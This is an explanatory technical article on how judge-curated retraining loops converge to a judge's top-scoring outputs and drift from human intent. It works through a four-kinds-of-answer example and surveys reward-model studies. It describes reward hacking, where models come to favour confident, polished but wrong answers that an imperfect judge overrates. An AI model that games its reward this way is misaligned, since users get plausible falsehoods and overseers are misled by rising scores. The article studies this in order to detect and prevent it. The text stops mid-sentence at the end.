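# How far judge-curated training drifts from what humans wanted

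## How a judge-curated training loop works and where it settles

A curated retraining loop trains generative models (programs that produce text, images or other media) in rounds. In each round, the current model generates outputs, a judge selects some of them, and retraining on the selected outputs produces a new model, called the next generation. The judge may be a reward model (a program that predicts how people would rate an output), a language model, a classifier or a group of users.

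Loops of this kind can arise without anyone planning them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses the image generator Midjourney as its example. A user types a prompt, Midjourney returns four images, and the user asks for a higher-resolution version of one. The dataset JourneyDB collects those enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from what users picked. Software can also do the picking, as in the LAION-Aesthetics datasets, which contain synthetic images filtered by a reward model trained on human ratings.

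A judge's scores rarely match what the people it represents want, and a training loop applies the same scores again in every round. How far the final model ends up from what those people wanted depends first on how the effects of the repeated scoring combine.

### One round

Write $p_t(x)$ for the probability that generation $t$ produces the output $x$, so that $p_0$ is the first model. A round begins when the current model produces $K$ candidates, independently of one another. The judge has a score $r_J(x)$ for every output, the judge score, and picks candidate $x_k$ with probability

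$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r_J(x_k)}}{e^{r_J(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r_J(x_K)}}$$

For two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. The version for $K$ candidates follows from R. Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. The judge picks the better of two candidates 73% of the time when their scores differ by one point, and 95% of the time when they differ by three. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

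The next model then trains on the picks by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it until the picked outputs are as probable as it can make them. With unlimited picks, and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the best fit is the distribution of the picks themselves. That gives the update rule

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r_J(x)}}{e^{r_J(x)} + e^{r_J(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r_J(x_{K-1})}}\right]$$

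where the average runs over the other $K-1$ candidates, all of them outputs of the current model. $H(x)$ is a growth factor. It equals $K$ times the chance that the judge picks $x$ out of a group in which $x$ is one of the candidates. A judge that chose blindly would pick $x$ with probability $1/K$, which makes $H$ equal to 1 and leaves the model as it was. Above 1, the output becomes more common in the next generation, and below 1 it becomes rarer.

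The growth factor $H$ never exceeds $K$, the number of candidates, so a choice among four images can at most quadruple the probability of any one image in a round. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove that $H$ averages to 1 over the current model and that a higher score always brings a higher growth factor. Two outputs with equal scores get equal factors, which determines what the final model looks like. The factor also depends on the other candidates' scores, so an output that gained probability in the first round can lose it in the tenth, once most of the other candidates score higher.

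Suppose that half of a model's outputs score 0 and half score 1, and that the judge chooses between two at a time. The factor for the higher-scoring half is 1.23, so its share rises from 50% to about 62% in one round and reaches 93% after five. The retraining step doesn't use the scores. The developer trains on the picks as on any other data, never sees the rejected candidates, and may not know that anyone has made a selection.

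### Many rounds

When $K$ is large, the random make-up of the group averages out and the growth factor becomes simply $e^{r_J(x)}$ divided by its average over the current model. This is Lemma 2.1 of Ferbach and colleagues. Since the divisor is the same for every output, the rounds multiply up neatly:

$$p_t(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r_J(x)}}{Z_t}$$

with $Z_t$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. After $t$ rounds, the starting probability of each output has grown or shrunk by the exponential of $t$ times its score. In the half-and-half case the odds in favour of the better outputs are $e^5$, or 148 to 1, after five rounds, a share of 99.3% against the 93% that choosing between pairs produces.

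The same formula turns up in a method that looks quite different. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to human comparisons and then trains the generative model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from where it began. The penalty uses the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

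$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes it. For example, if a model stops producing outputs that made up nine tenths of its original probability, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, its divergence from the original model is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats. If it keeps only a hundredth, the divergence is about 4.6 nats.

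RLHF finds the distribution $p$ that maximises the average of $r_J$ minus $\beta\, D(p \,\|\, p_0)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r_J(x)/\beta}$. This matches the formula for the loop when $\beta = 1/t$, so with very many candidates per choice, $t$ rounds of curation and retraining produce the same model as RLHF with a penalty of weight $1/t$. A developer chooses $\beta$ in RLHF, but in the loop the number of rounds determines it. The weight is 1 after the first round and a tenth after the tenth, and it keeps falling for as long as the rounds continue. The number of rounds and the spread of the scores enter the formula only as a product, so five rounds with a judge whose scores lie twice as far apart have the same effect as ten with the original judge.

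The equivalence is exact only in the limit of infinitely many candidates. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) acknowledge that no human can choose among infinitely many candidates, and use that case as an idealisation to make the mathematics tractable. When $K$ is small, the cap on the growth factor slows the loop, but the loop still reaches the same outcome.

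### Where the loop comes to rest

Lemma 2.2 of Ferbach and colleagues gives a guaranteed gain per round for any $K$ of at least two. If $r_*$ is the highest judge score within the first model's reach, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{r_J}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[e^{r_J}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{t}\left[e^{r_J}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The average of the exponentiated score rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in score. But the average cannot exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the gains must shrink toward zero, and the variance must shrink with them.

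It follows that a distribution is a fixed point, one that another round leaves unchanged, exactly when all its outputs have the same score. Many distributions meet this condition. For example, a model could produce only mediocre outputs with the same score, and the judge would have no reason to prefer one over another. Most of these fixed points are unstable. If that model had even a small chance of producing a higher-scoring output, further rounds would make such outputs more common until they replaced the mediocre ones.

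Theorem 2.1 identifies the fixed point that the loop in fact approaches. Call the top set $A$ the outputs, among those the first model can produce, to which the judge gives its highest score. The loop converges to

$$p_*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{P_0(A)} \;\text{ for } x \text{ in } A, \qquad p_*(x) = 0 \;\text{ elsewhere}$$

which is the first model's own distribution, cut down to the top set and rescaled. The argument has two parts. The share of outputs in the top set never falls and in the end approaches one, which is the laborious part of the proof. Inside the top set every output has the same score, hence the same growth factor, so the proportions there never change. If the first model gave formal top-set answers twice as often as informal ones, the final model does too. The judge determines which outputs survive, and the first model determines how often each survivor appears. Zhao and colleagues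 later proved the same convergence for judges whose scores carry random noise.

The size of a score difference affects how quickly the loop reaches its end state, but not what that end state is. In the limit, an output that scores a hundredth of a point below the best disappears, just as one ten points below does. But when two equally common outputs score a hundredth of a point apart, the odds between them take about 460 rounds to reach 100 to 1, even with unlimited candidates. A loop that stops after a handful of rounds will have removed the outputs the judge scores lowest, but will have barely changed the balance between outputs with nearly equal scores.

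Small experiments behave as the theory predicts. Ferbach and colleagues started from an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, selection kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. The judge score was five times the probability that a picture showed an airplane, as estimated by a separate image classifier. Over ten rounds the average score rose steadily and the output collapsed to airplanes. Separate CIFAR-10 runs in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) had similar results when nobody tampered with the selection. The expected score rose, and airplanes, again the most preferred class, made up a growing share of the output.

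### What the proofs assume

The theorem assumes a fixed judge, with the same $r_J$ in every round. Wei and colleagues instead let users' tastes move towards what the model shows them. Any single output can then become the end point, depending on where the model and users began. The theorem also assumes one judge and no training data besides the judge's picks. Mixing human data into every round changes the end point, and disagreement among curators can change it too. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) examines the case of disagreeing curators.

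The next generation equals the distribution of the picks only with perfect learning and unlimited samples, neither of which exists in practice. With finite samples, a rare output with the highest score may not come up in the first round or two, so the judge cannot pick it then. The loop may then settle on the best of what remains.

Finally, the first model must put some probability on the top set. Lemma 2.2 requires only some probability on scores arbitrarily close to the highest. The difference matters when scores vary continuously, because the maximum may then belong to a single image that has probability zero. If so, the average score still rises to its maximum, but the distribution keeps narrowing and never converges in KL divergence. Ferbach and colleagues avoided this in a toy experiment by giving all points within a fixed distance of the target the same top score. A language model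 with a cap on length has finitely many possible outputs and gives nearly all of them some probability, so the assumption is easy to meet in theory for text. However, the top set's probability can still be far too small to matter at any realistic number of samples.

### Judge error and drift

The formulas so far include the judge score but not what people wanted. Human value, $r_H(x)$, is the score that the people whose intent matters would give an output on reflection. Judge error is $r_J(x) - r_H(x)$, which is positive where the judge overrates an output. An error that is the same for every output is harmless, because the choice rule depends only on differences between scores. When users pick for themselves and pick what they would endorse on reflection, the error is zero and the loop optimises human preferences, as Ferbach and colleagues put it in their paper's title. Otherwise the loop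 optimises $r_J$, including its error.

Human value is an idealisation, because people disagree with one another and the same person may choose differently on different days. Zhao and colleagues point to substantial disagreement between raters in the preference data behind summarisation systems and chat assistants. They model a choice by adding a random term to the shared score, which covers both differences in taste and inconsistency. Recorded choices are therefore noisy evidence about $r_H$, and an average over many people may match the view of none of them. The raters may also be unrepresentative. The reward model behind LAION-Aesthetics was trained on ratings from the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset, and Ferbach and colleagues relay a warning in that dataset's documentation that its raters lacked diversity and were mostly Western, educated and rich. A reward model could reproduce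 those ratings perfectly and still be wrong about what other people prefer.

Drift is the shortfall in average human value of a generation, or of the fixed point, against a stated comparison. Two comparisons are useful, and they can disagree:

$$\text{against the first model: } \; \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r_H] - \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[r_H]$$

$$\text{against the best available output: } \; \max_x r_H(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[r_H]$$

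where the maximum runs over what the first model can produce. Suppose the first model's outputs average 5 on some scale of human value, its best possible output is worth 9, and the loop settles at 6. Drift against the first model is then −1, an improvement, while drift against the best available output is 3. The former tells a developer whether running the loop was worthwhile, the latter how much a perfect judge would have added.

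A second CIFAR-10 run by Ferbach and colleagues suggests how judge error can enter unnoticed. The judge score was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever that answer was. Although the score names no class, the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew increasingly uneven over the rounds. Someone might well adopt this score as a rough test of whether a picture is clear. If they wanted clear pictures of all ten classes, they would have seen the score rise while the mix became less balanced.

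Drift differs from model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes collapse to the indiscriminate reuse of model output. Finite samples and imperfect fitting lose information in each generation, starting with rare cases. Drift can occur without these losses, because selection alone moves the model even when learning is perfect, and a model that has drifted a long way may still produce fluent, polished work. The terms do overlap in the literature. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, and one of them, variance shrinking towards zero, would also cover a curated loop whose top set holds a single output.

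## What the final model keeps of human intent

The loop ends at the first model's distribution cut down to the judge's top set $A$, which is enough to work out how much human value survives. Averaging $r_H$ over the fixed point gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_*}[r_H] = \frac{1}{P_0(A)} \sum_{x \in A} p_0(x)\, r_H(x)$$

The final model's average quality is therefore the average quality of the outputs in the top set $A$, weighted by how often the first model produced each one. The judge's scores affect this average only by determining which outputs are in $A$.

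All outputs in $A$ have the same judge score $r_*$, and human value is judge score minus judge error, so an equivalent formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_*}[r_H] = r_* - \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\,r_J - r_H \mid A\,\right]$$

The last term is the average judge error over the top set $A$. Errors on other outputs matter only if they put a bad output into $A$ or keep a good one out. Drift against the best available output is zero exactly when humans would give every output in $A$ the highest value of any output the first model can produce. A judge can meet that condition even if it leaves some of the best outputs out of $A$, in which case the final model's outputs are less varied but their average value is no lower.

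### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a model answers questions, and all its answers fall into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | Starting share | Human value | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge-pleasing but wrong | 0.01 | −1 | 2.5 |

An answer of the fourth kind might be confident, well organised and false. The judge gives the other three kinds the same scores humans would. The first model's average human value is 0.60 × 1 + 0.29 × 0 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.79.

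This judge is very good by the usual measure, which is how often it ranks two answers of different kinds as humans would. Two random answers from the first model differ in kind with probability 1 − (0.60² + 0.29² + 0.10² + 0.01²), or 0.546. The judge gets the order wrong only when one answer is judge-pleasing but wrong and the other is not, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.020. It therefore agrees with humans on 96.4% of pairs that differ in kind. Its average error over the first model's answers is 0.035 points.

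Only the fourth kind of output gets the highest judge score, 2.5, so the final model produces nothing else. Average human value falls from 0.79 in the first model to −1 in the final one. The drift is 1.79 relative to the first model and 3 relative to the best available output. The judge's error on the fourth kind is 3.5, a hundred times its average error on the first model's outputs.

If the fourth score drops from 2.5 to 1.9, the judge still overrates these answers by 2.9 points and ranks them above ordinary and poor ones. But excellent answers now have the highest score, so the final model gives only excellent answers, and average human value rises to 2, the best available. Agreement with humans increases by less than half a percentage point, to 96.7%.

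A judge can also misrank most pairs of answers and cause no final drift. For example, a judge might score excellent answers 3, judge-pleasing ones 2, poor ones 1 and ordinary ones 0. It would correctly rank only the pairs that include an excellent answer, which are 33% of the total. That is worse than chance, but the loop still ends with only excellent answers.

| Judge | Pairs ranked as humans would | Final model | Final human value |
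|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth kind scores 2.5 | 96.4% | Judge-pleasing but wrong only | −1 |
| Fourth kind scores 2.0 | 96.4%, with ties as misses | Ten excellent to one judge-pleasing | 1.73 |
| Fourth kind scores 1.9 | 96.7% | Excellent only | 2 |
| Lower three kinds in reverse order | 33.0% | Excellent only | 2 |

The outcome changes abruptly when the fourth score passes 2. A judge that gives these answers 2.01 leads to the same final model as one that gives them 2.5.

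### Rescaled scores and tied scores

Any change to the judge's scores that preserves their order, such as rescaling, leaves the top-scoring set unchanged and affects only the speed of the loop. Making the scores less extreme therefore slows the drift from human intent but doesn't correct it.

When outputs tie exactly for the top score, however, they all remain in their original proportions. If the fourth kind scores 2.0, it ties with the excellent answers, and the final model gives ten excellent answers for every judge-pleasing one, as the first model did. The average human value is then (0.10 × 2 − 0.01) / 0.11, or 1.73.

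Ties therefore preserve variety, which is useful where several answers are equally good. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), includes 102 prompts of this type, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on them if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. In a curated loop, such a judge would remove the incorrect answers first. But if it scored "green" even slightly above "red", enough further rounds would remove "red" too, and the model would end up naming a single colour.

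Tied scores can also preserve bad outputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a flawed judge may give the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If that score is the highest, no number of rounds will separate the two, and the final model will produce fabricated arguments and valid proofs in the same ratio as the first. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a study of selection by learned reward models, found some tied score on 73.2% of prompts in its median case, but ties across the boundary of the top four candidates on only 7.0%.

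### What average agreement leaves out

Average agreement weights each pair of outputs by how often it comes up. The top set may be a tiny part of the first model's output, in which case errors there barely affect the average. Suppose the fourth kind in the example made up only one answer in 10,000, with ordinary answers taking the rest of its share. The judge that scores it 2.5 would then agree with humans on 99.96% of pairs, and the final human value would still be −1. No level of agreement short of 100% rules this out. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a smaller example, with two points, in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive in training.

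The correlation between judge score and human value has the same weakness. Over the first model's answers, the correlation is 0.84 when the fourth kind scores 2.5 and 0.89 when it scores 1.9, so the two judges would probably seem similar. Labelling accuracy is also weak evidence about a judge's highest scores. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Ferbach and colleagues, the classifier whose confidence served as the judge labelled 92.39% of test pictures correctly, but selection by its confidence still made the mix of classes uneven.

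A judge need not have a gross blind spot for this to happen. It is enough that its scores for wrong answers vary more than its scores for right ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates $N$ candidates and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. Let the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If $\mu_c > \mu_w$ but $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, selection helps at first and later does harm. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at roughly

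$$N^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose the judge's scores average 2 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The judge then ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 87% of the time, but at about 3,000 candidates, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about as high as the highest-scoring correct one.

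The curated loop has the same property. With unlimited candidates, $t$ rounds multiply the weight of a group whose scores are normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, by $e^{t\mu + t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The $t^2$ term eventually dominates, so the group with the wider spread ends up with nearly all the weight, regardless of the groups' mean scores. Real scores have a maximum, so the calculation holds only over the range where a normal curve fits them.

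*Whether or Where?* offers some evidence on what the overrated outputs look like. Among answers to MBPP+, a set of programming problems, the highest-scoring errors were polished rather than malformed. These errors also depended on which model wrote the answers. For one reward model, Eurus, accuracy with 32 candidates was 0.011 below its peak on answers from Llama 3 8B and 0.178 below its peak on answers from Claude 3 Haiku. So even on the same task, the answers a judge scores highest can be good for one starting model and bad for another.

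Before the limit, lower-scored outputs still count for something. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much. They assume that human value is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the first model's outputs, and that the judge assigns the same evenly spread scores to the wrong outputs. Let $h(u)$ be the human value of outputs to which the judge gives score $u$. Their result for RLHF with penalty weight $\beta = 1/t$, which is also the result of $t$ rounds with unlimited candidates, is an average human value of

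$$\frac{\int_0^1 h(u)\,e^{tu}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{tu}\,du}$$

The factor $e^{tu}$ shifts the weight in this average toward the highest-scored outputs as training continues. The top tenth carries 15% of the weight after one round, 63% after ten, and 99% after fifty. Zhang and colleagues also computed what happens when the judge orders a small top portion correctly, such as the best 10%, and misgrades everything else. The result quickly approaches that of a perfect judge as the model moves away from its starting point.

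By contrast, a judge that reverses the order of the best outputs produces results that look acceptable at first and then deteriorate. How far they fall depends on how many outputs are reversed. If the judge reverses the top tenth, human value in the limit is 0.9, compared with the first model's average of 0.5. If it reverses the top half, the limit is 0.5, which is no gain over the first model. Misordering only the very best outputs is therefore a mild fault. The disastrous result in the four-kinds example comes from a judge that gives its highest score to the worst answers.

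*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that makes outputs more probable when they score above the current average. It proves that if a judge is wrong only about outputs that the first model rarely produces, training on its scores for a fixed time gives almost the same model as training on human value. But the probability the proof allows for those outputs shrinks exponentially as the training time grows, so any error on an output with positive probability eventually falls outside the guarantee. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the claim that rare errors can decide everything, because it leaves open what they do in a long run.

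### Judge accuracy and the model trained on it

Researchers have recently tested whether a judge's benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the model trained on its scores. Most experiments use reinforcement learning rather than a curated loop. The results are relevant to both, since RLHF and the loop lead to the same formula under idealised conditions. However, the training runs are short and end far from any limit.

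Malik and colleagues carried out the largest comparison. In their benchmark, a judge must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They scored 113 reward models and then used each to choose among 16 candidates on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87, so average accuracy is a good guide for a single round of selection.

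Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train copies of the same language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good models, and some of the highest-scoring ones did badly. Performance dropped sharply when a reward model was derived from a different base model than the one being trained, or had learned from a different distribution of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, which would hide any later decline.

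The four-kinds example shows how a judge can pass a test with 16 candidates and still fail in a loop. If the judge that scores the fourth kind 2.5 always keeps the answer it scores highest out of 16, the selected answers are excellent 70% of the time and judge-pleasing but wrong 15% of the time. Their average human value is 1.40, a clear improvement on 0.79. A developer who looked only at that figure would have good reason to adopt the judge, but the model's average human value would fall to −1 if the loop ran long enough.

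Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that more accurate judges could produce smaller gains in the models they trained. In simulated experiments, they used a gold reward model to stand in for humans and trained five other reward models on its preferences to serve as judges. They made another judge by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order, which kept it perfectly accurate. After one pass over the training prompts, a judge's accuracy correlated with the trained model's gain in gold score at −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the model's own outputs, and at −0.51 when it was measured on outputs from a standard dataset. The variance of the judge's scores on the model's outputs before training correlated with the gain at 0.83, and a combination of variance and accuracy at 0.94.

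These negative correlations reflect how quickly the model improves more than how good it eventually becomes. The squeezed judge ranks everything correctly, so a loop that used it would end with the best outputs, but it would get there slowly, and one pass over the prompts measures only early progress. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the sign of the correlation depends on which judges a study includes, and theirs included this artificial one. When they trained for longer, gains from the imperfect judges levelled off sooner and could reverse. They also prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal in best-of-N sampling, which doesn't depend on training speed.

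Shang and colleagues tested the relation on a wider set of models, training four language models with each of 13 reward models and again using a gold reward model as the standard. They also tried adjusting accuracy by not counting mistakes in which a judge ranks a bad answer above a good one but scores the bad answer below the model's current average, since training will tend to suppress that answer anyway. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted better than plain accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

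Under their theory, some of the judge's errors also help. Policy gradient training can get stuck on a mediocre answer that the initial model gives often, because common outputs gain probability faster than rare ones. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can help the model find a better one. The curated loop doesn't have this particular problem, because an output's growth factor doesn't depend on how common it already is.

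*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to the four-kinds example. It compares two judges that explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy was nearly equal on three benchmarks (74.1% vs. 74.7%, 87.9% vs. 88.5%, and 65.2% vs. 65.1%). Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a separate copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The judge's scores rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

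Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the judges' reasons. In one of their examples, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bulleted list as the reason. The mistake doesn't affect the verdict on that pair, but over many rounds of optimisation, a judge with this habit would favour lists over sympathy. On one benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, with a similar gap on the other two benchmarks. Two judges are too few to establish a general relation, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, assessed their reasons. But when Lai and colleagues trained judges to match reference explanations as well as verdicts, models trained with those judges improved.

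Zhang and colleagues tested more directly how much the top scores matter. Their judges graded answers with rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written by GPT-4.1, which also stood in for humans. The researchers refined some rubrics by comparing two good answers and others by comparing two great ones. On pairs from a weak model, the rubrics refined with good answers were slightly more accurate, at 67.9% against 66.7%. On pairs from a strong model, those refined with great answers were more accurate, at 45.8% against 42.2%. Training with the great-answer rubrics also produced the better model in all three domains. In health, its answers beat those of a fixed comparison model 26.5% of the time, against 22.4% for the model trained with the good-answer rubrics. However, accuracy on strong pairs did not perfectly predict which rubrics would produce the better model. Rubrics refined with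 several diverse great answers were slightly less accurate on those pairs than rubrics refined with less diverse great answers (47.9% against 49.2%), but training with them produced a slightly better model.

Someone choosing a judge for a curated loop should therefore look at the outputs it scores highest, using candidates from the model that will go into the loop. *SWE-RM* (2025), a study of reward models for software engineering agents, uses a suitable measure, the probability that the highest-scored of $k$ attempts is correct. In the four-kinds example with $k = 100$, the top answer is judge-pleasing but wrong in 63% of groups when the judge gives that kind a score of 2.5, and almost never when the judge gives it 1.9. The same two judges differed by less than half a percentage point in pairwise agreement. The test can still only catch bad outputs that appear in the sample. If only one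 answer in 10,000 were of the fourth kind, about 1% of groups of 100 would contain one, and a developer could easily miss it.

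## How judge errors grow from round to round

The fixed point describes a loop that has run for a very long time. A loop that stops after three or ten rounds leaves the model short of that point, and human value may not fall steadily on the way there. In the four-kinds example, human value rises for the first two rounds but eventually ends at −1. A short calculation gives the change in each round.

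### The change in a single round

With very many candidates per choice, one round multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r_J(x)}$ and divides it by the average of $e^{r_J}$ over the current model, as Ferbach and colleagues showed. The next generation's average human value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[r_H] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t\left[r_H\, e^{r_J}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_t\left[e^{r_J}\right]}$$

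Subtracting the current average, $\mathbb{E}_t[r_H]$, from both sides leaves $\mathbb{E}_t[r_H e^{r_J}] - \mathbb{E}_t[r_H]\,\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_J}]$ in the numerator, which is the definition of a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[r_H] - \mathbb{E}_t[r_H] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t\left(r_H,\, e^{r_J}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_t\left[e^{r_J}\right]}$$

The covariance is positive when outputs that the judge scores above average also tend to have above-average human value. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether a round helps or harms. The same identity is the selection term of the Price equation in evolutionary biology, with reproductive fitness in place of $e^{r_J}$.

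We can replace $r_H$ in the formula with any other property of the outputs. If we use $r_J$, the covariance is never negative, because the exponential of $r_J$ increases with $r_J$, so the average judge score cannot fall. If we use judge error, the formula gives the growth of the average error. Since human value is judge score minus judge error, average human value changes in each round by the gain in average score minus the gain in average error.

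When each choice is among only a few candidates, the growth factor is $H$ instead of $e^{r_J}$ divided by its average. Because $H$ averages to 1, the change in human value is $\mathrm{Cov}_t(r_H, H)$.

### The path of the four-kinds example

The table follows the judge that scores judge-pleasing but wrong answers 2.5, with unlimited candidates.

| Generation | Excellent | Judge-pleasing but wrong | Average judge score | Average judge error | Average human value |
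|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 26.6% | 4.4% | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 46.8% | 12.7% | 1.63 | 0.45 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 57.0% | 25.6% | 1.95 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 54.1% | 39.9% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 33.1% | 66.4% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 6.3% | 93.7% | 2.47 | 3.28 | −0.81 |

In the first round, human value rises by about 0.15 because poor answers become rarer and by 0.20 because excellent ones become more common. Judge-pleasing answers more than quadruple their share, but they start out so rare that this lowers human value by only 0.06. In the third round they lower it by 0.28, while changes in the other three kinds of answer together add 0.15. The judge and its mistakes are the same in both rounds. The loss is larger in the third because the model by then produces judge-pleasing answers one time in eight.

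The judge score rises throughout, but more and more slowly, much as it would in a successful run. Someone who looked only at that column could not tell generation 2 from a stage where the loop had begun to do harm.

Human value rises and falls more slowly when the judge chooses between two candidates instead of very many. It peaks at 1.32 in generation 6, is still 1.00 in generation 10, and drops below the first model's 0.79 in generation 12. With unlimited candidates, it drops below 0.79 in generation 4. The peak is also higher with two candidates because the growth factor cannot exceed 2, so judge-pleasing answers gain less on excellent ones in each round, while poor and ordinary answers still disappear.

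A rarer mistake takes longer to show. Suppose good answers start with share $g$ and overrated ones with share $q$, and the judge scores the overrated ones $\delta$ points higher. With unlimited candidates, the overrated answers become more common than the good ones after $\log(g/q)/\delta$ rounds, which is 4.6 rounds in the example. If overrated answers were a hundred times rarer, at one in 10,000, this would take 13.8 rounds, about nine more. Human value would reach 1.93 before ending at −1, as before.

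### Why the covariance turns negative

At the start, the judge correctly assesses many of the ways answers differ, and most differences in score reflect real differences in value. Selection gradually removes these differences. Poor answers are nearly gone after two rounds and ordinary ones after five, so scoring them correctly no longer has any effect. The remaining answers are either excellent or judge-pleasing, and the half-point difference between their scores is entirely due to judge error.

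The increases in score and error show the same shift. In the first round of the example, the average score rises by 0.40 points and the average error by 0.12. In the fourth, the score rises by 0.19 and the error by 0.50. Human value starts to fall once the error grows faster than the score.

Some judge errors never lower human value. Suppose that a judge's error is independent of human value over the first model's outputs, like random noise fixed for each output. The weight after $t$ rounds, $e^{t r_J}$, is then the product of a factor that depends only on human value and one that depends only on error, so human value and error stay independent in every generation. The covariance of $r_H$ with $e^{r_J}$ is therefore never negative, and human value never falls. If human value and error are both normally distributed, each round raises human value by its variance, $\sigma_H^2$, and the judge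 score by $\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_e^2$, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the error. The judge score thus overstates the improvement. For human value to fall, the error must be concentrated on outputs that people value less, as in the four-kinds example.

### When only some of the picks are faithful

Users who select outputs for a platform may include some who pick by other standards than the rest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* models this as a mixture. A fraction $\phi$ of the picks follows a different score, $\tilde r$, and the rest follow the users' real preferences, which correspond to $r_H$ here. The paper tracks the average of $e^{r_H}$ instead of $r_H$. With unlimited candidates, its update rule gives an exact change of

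$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r_H}] - \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_H}] = (1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r_H})}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_H}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(e^{r_H}, e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The faithful picks contribute a variance, which is never negative, and the unfaithful ones a covariance, which may be. Lemma 3.3 of the paper turns this into bounds for any number of candidates $K$. The lower bound on the change is

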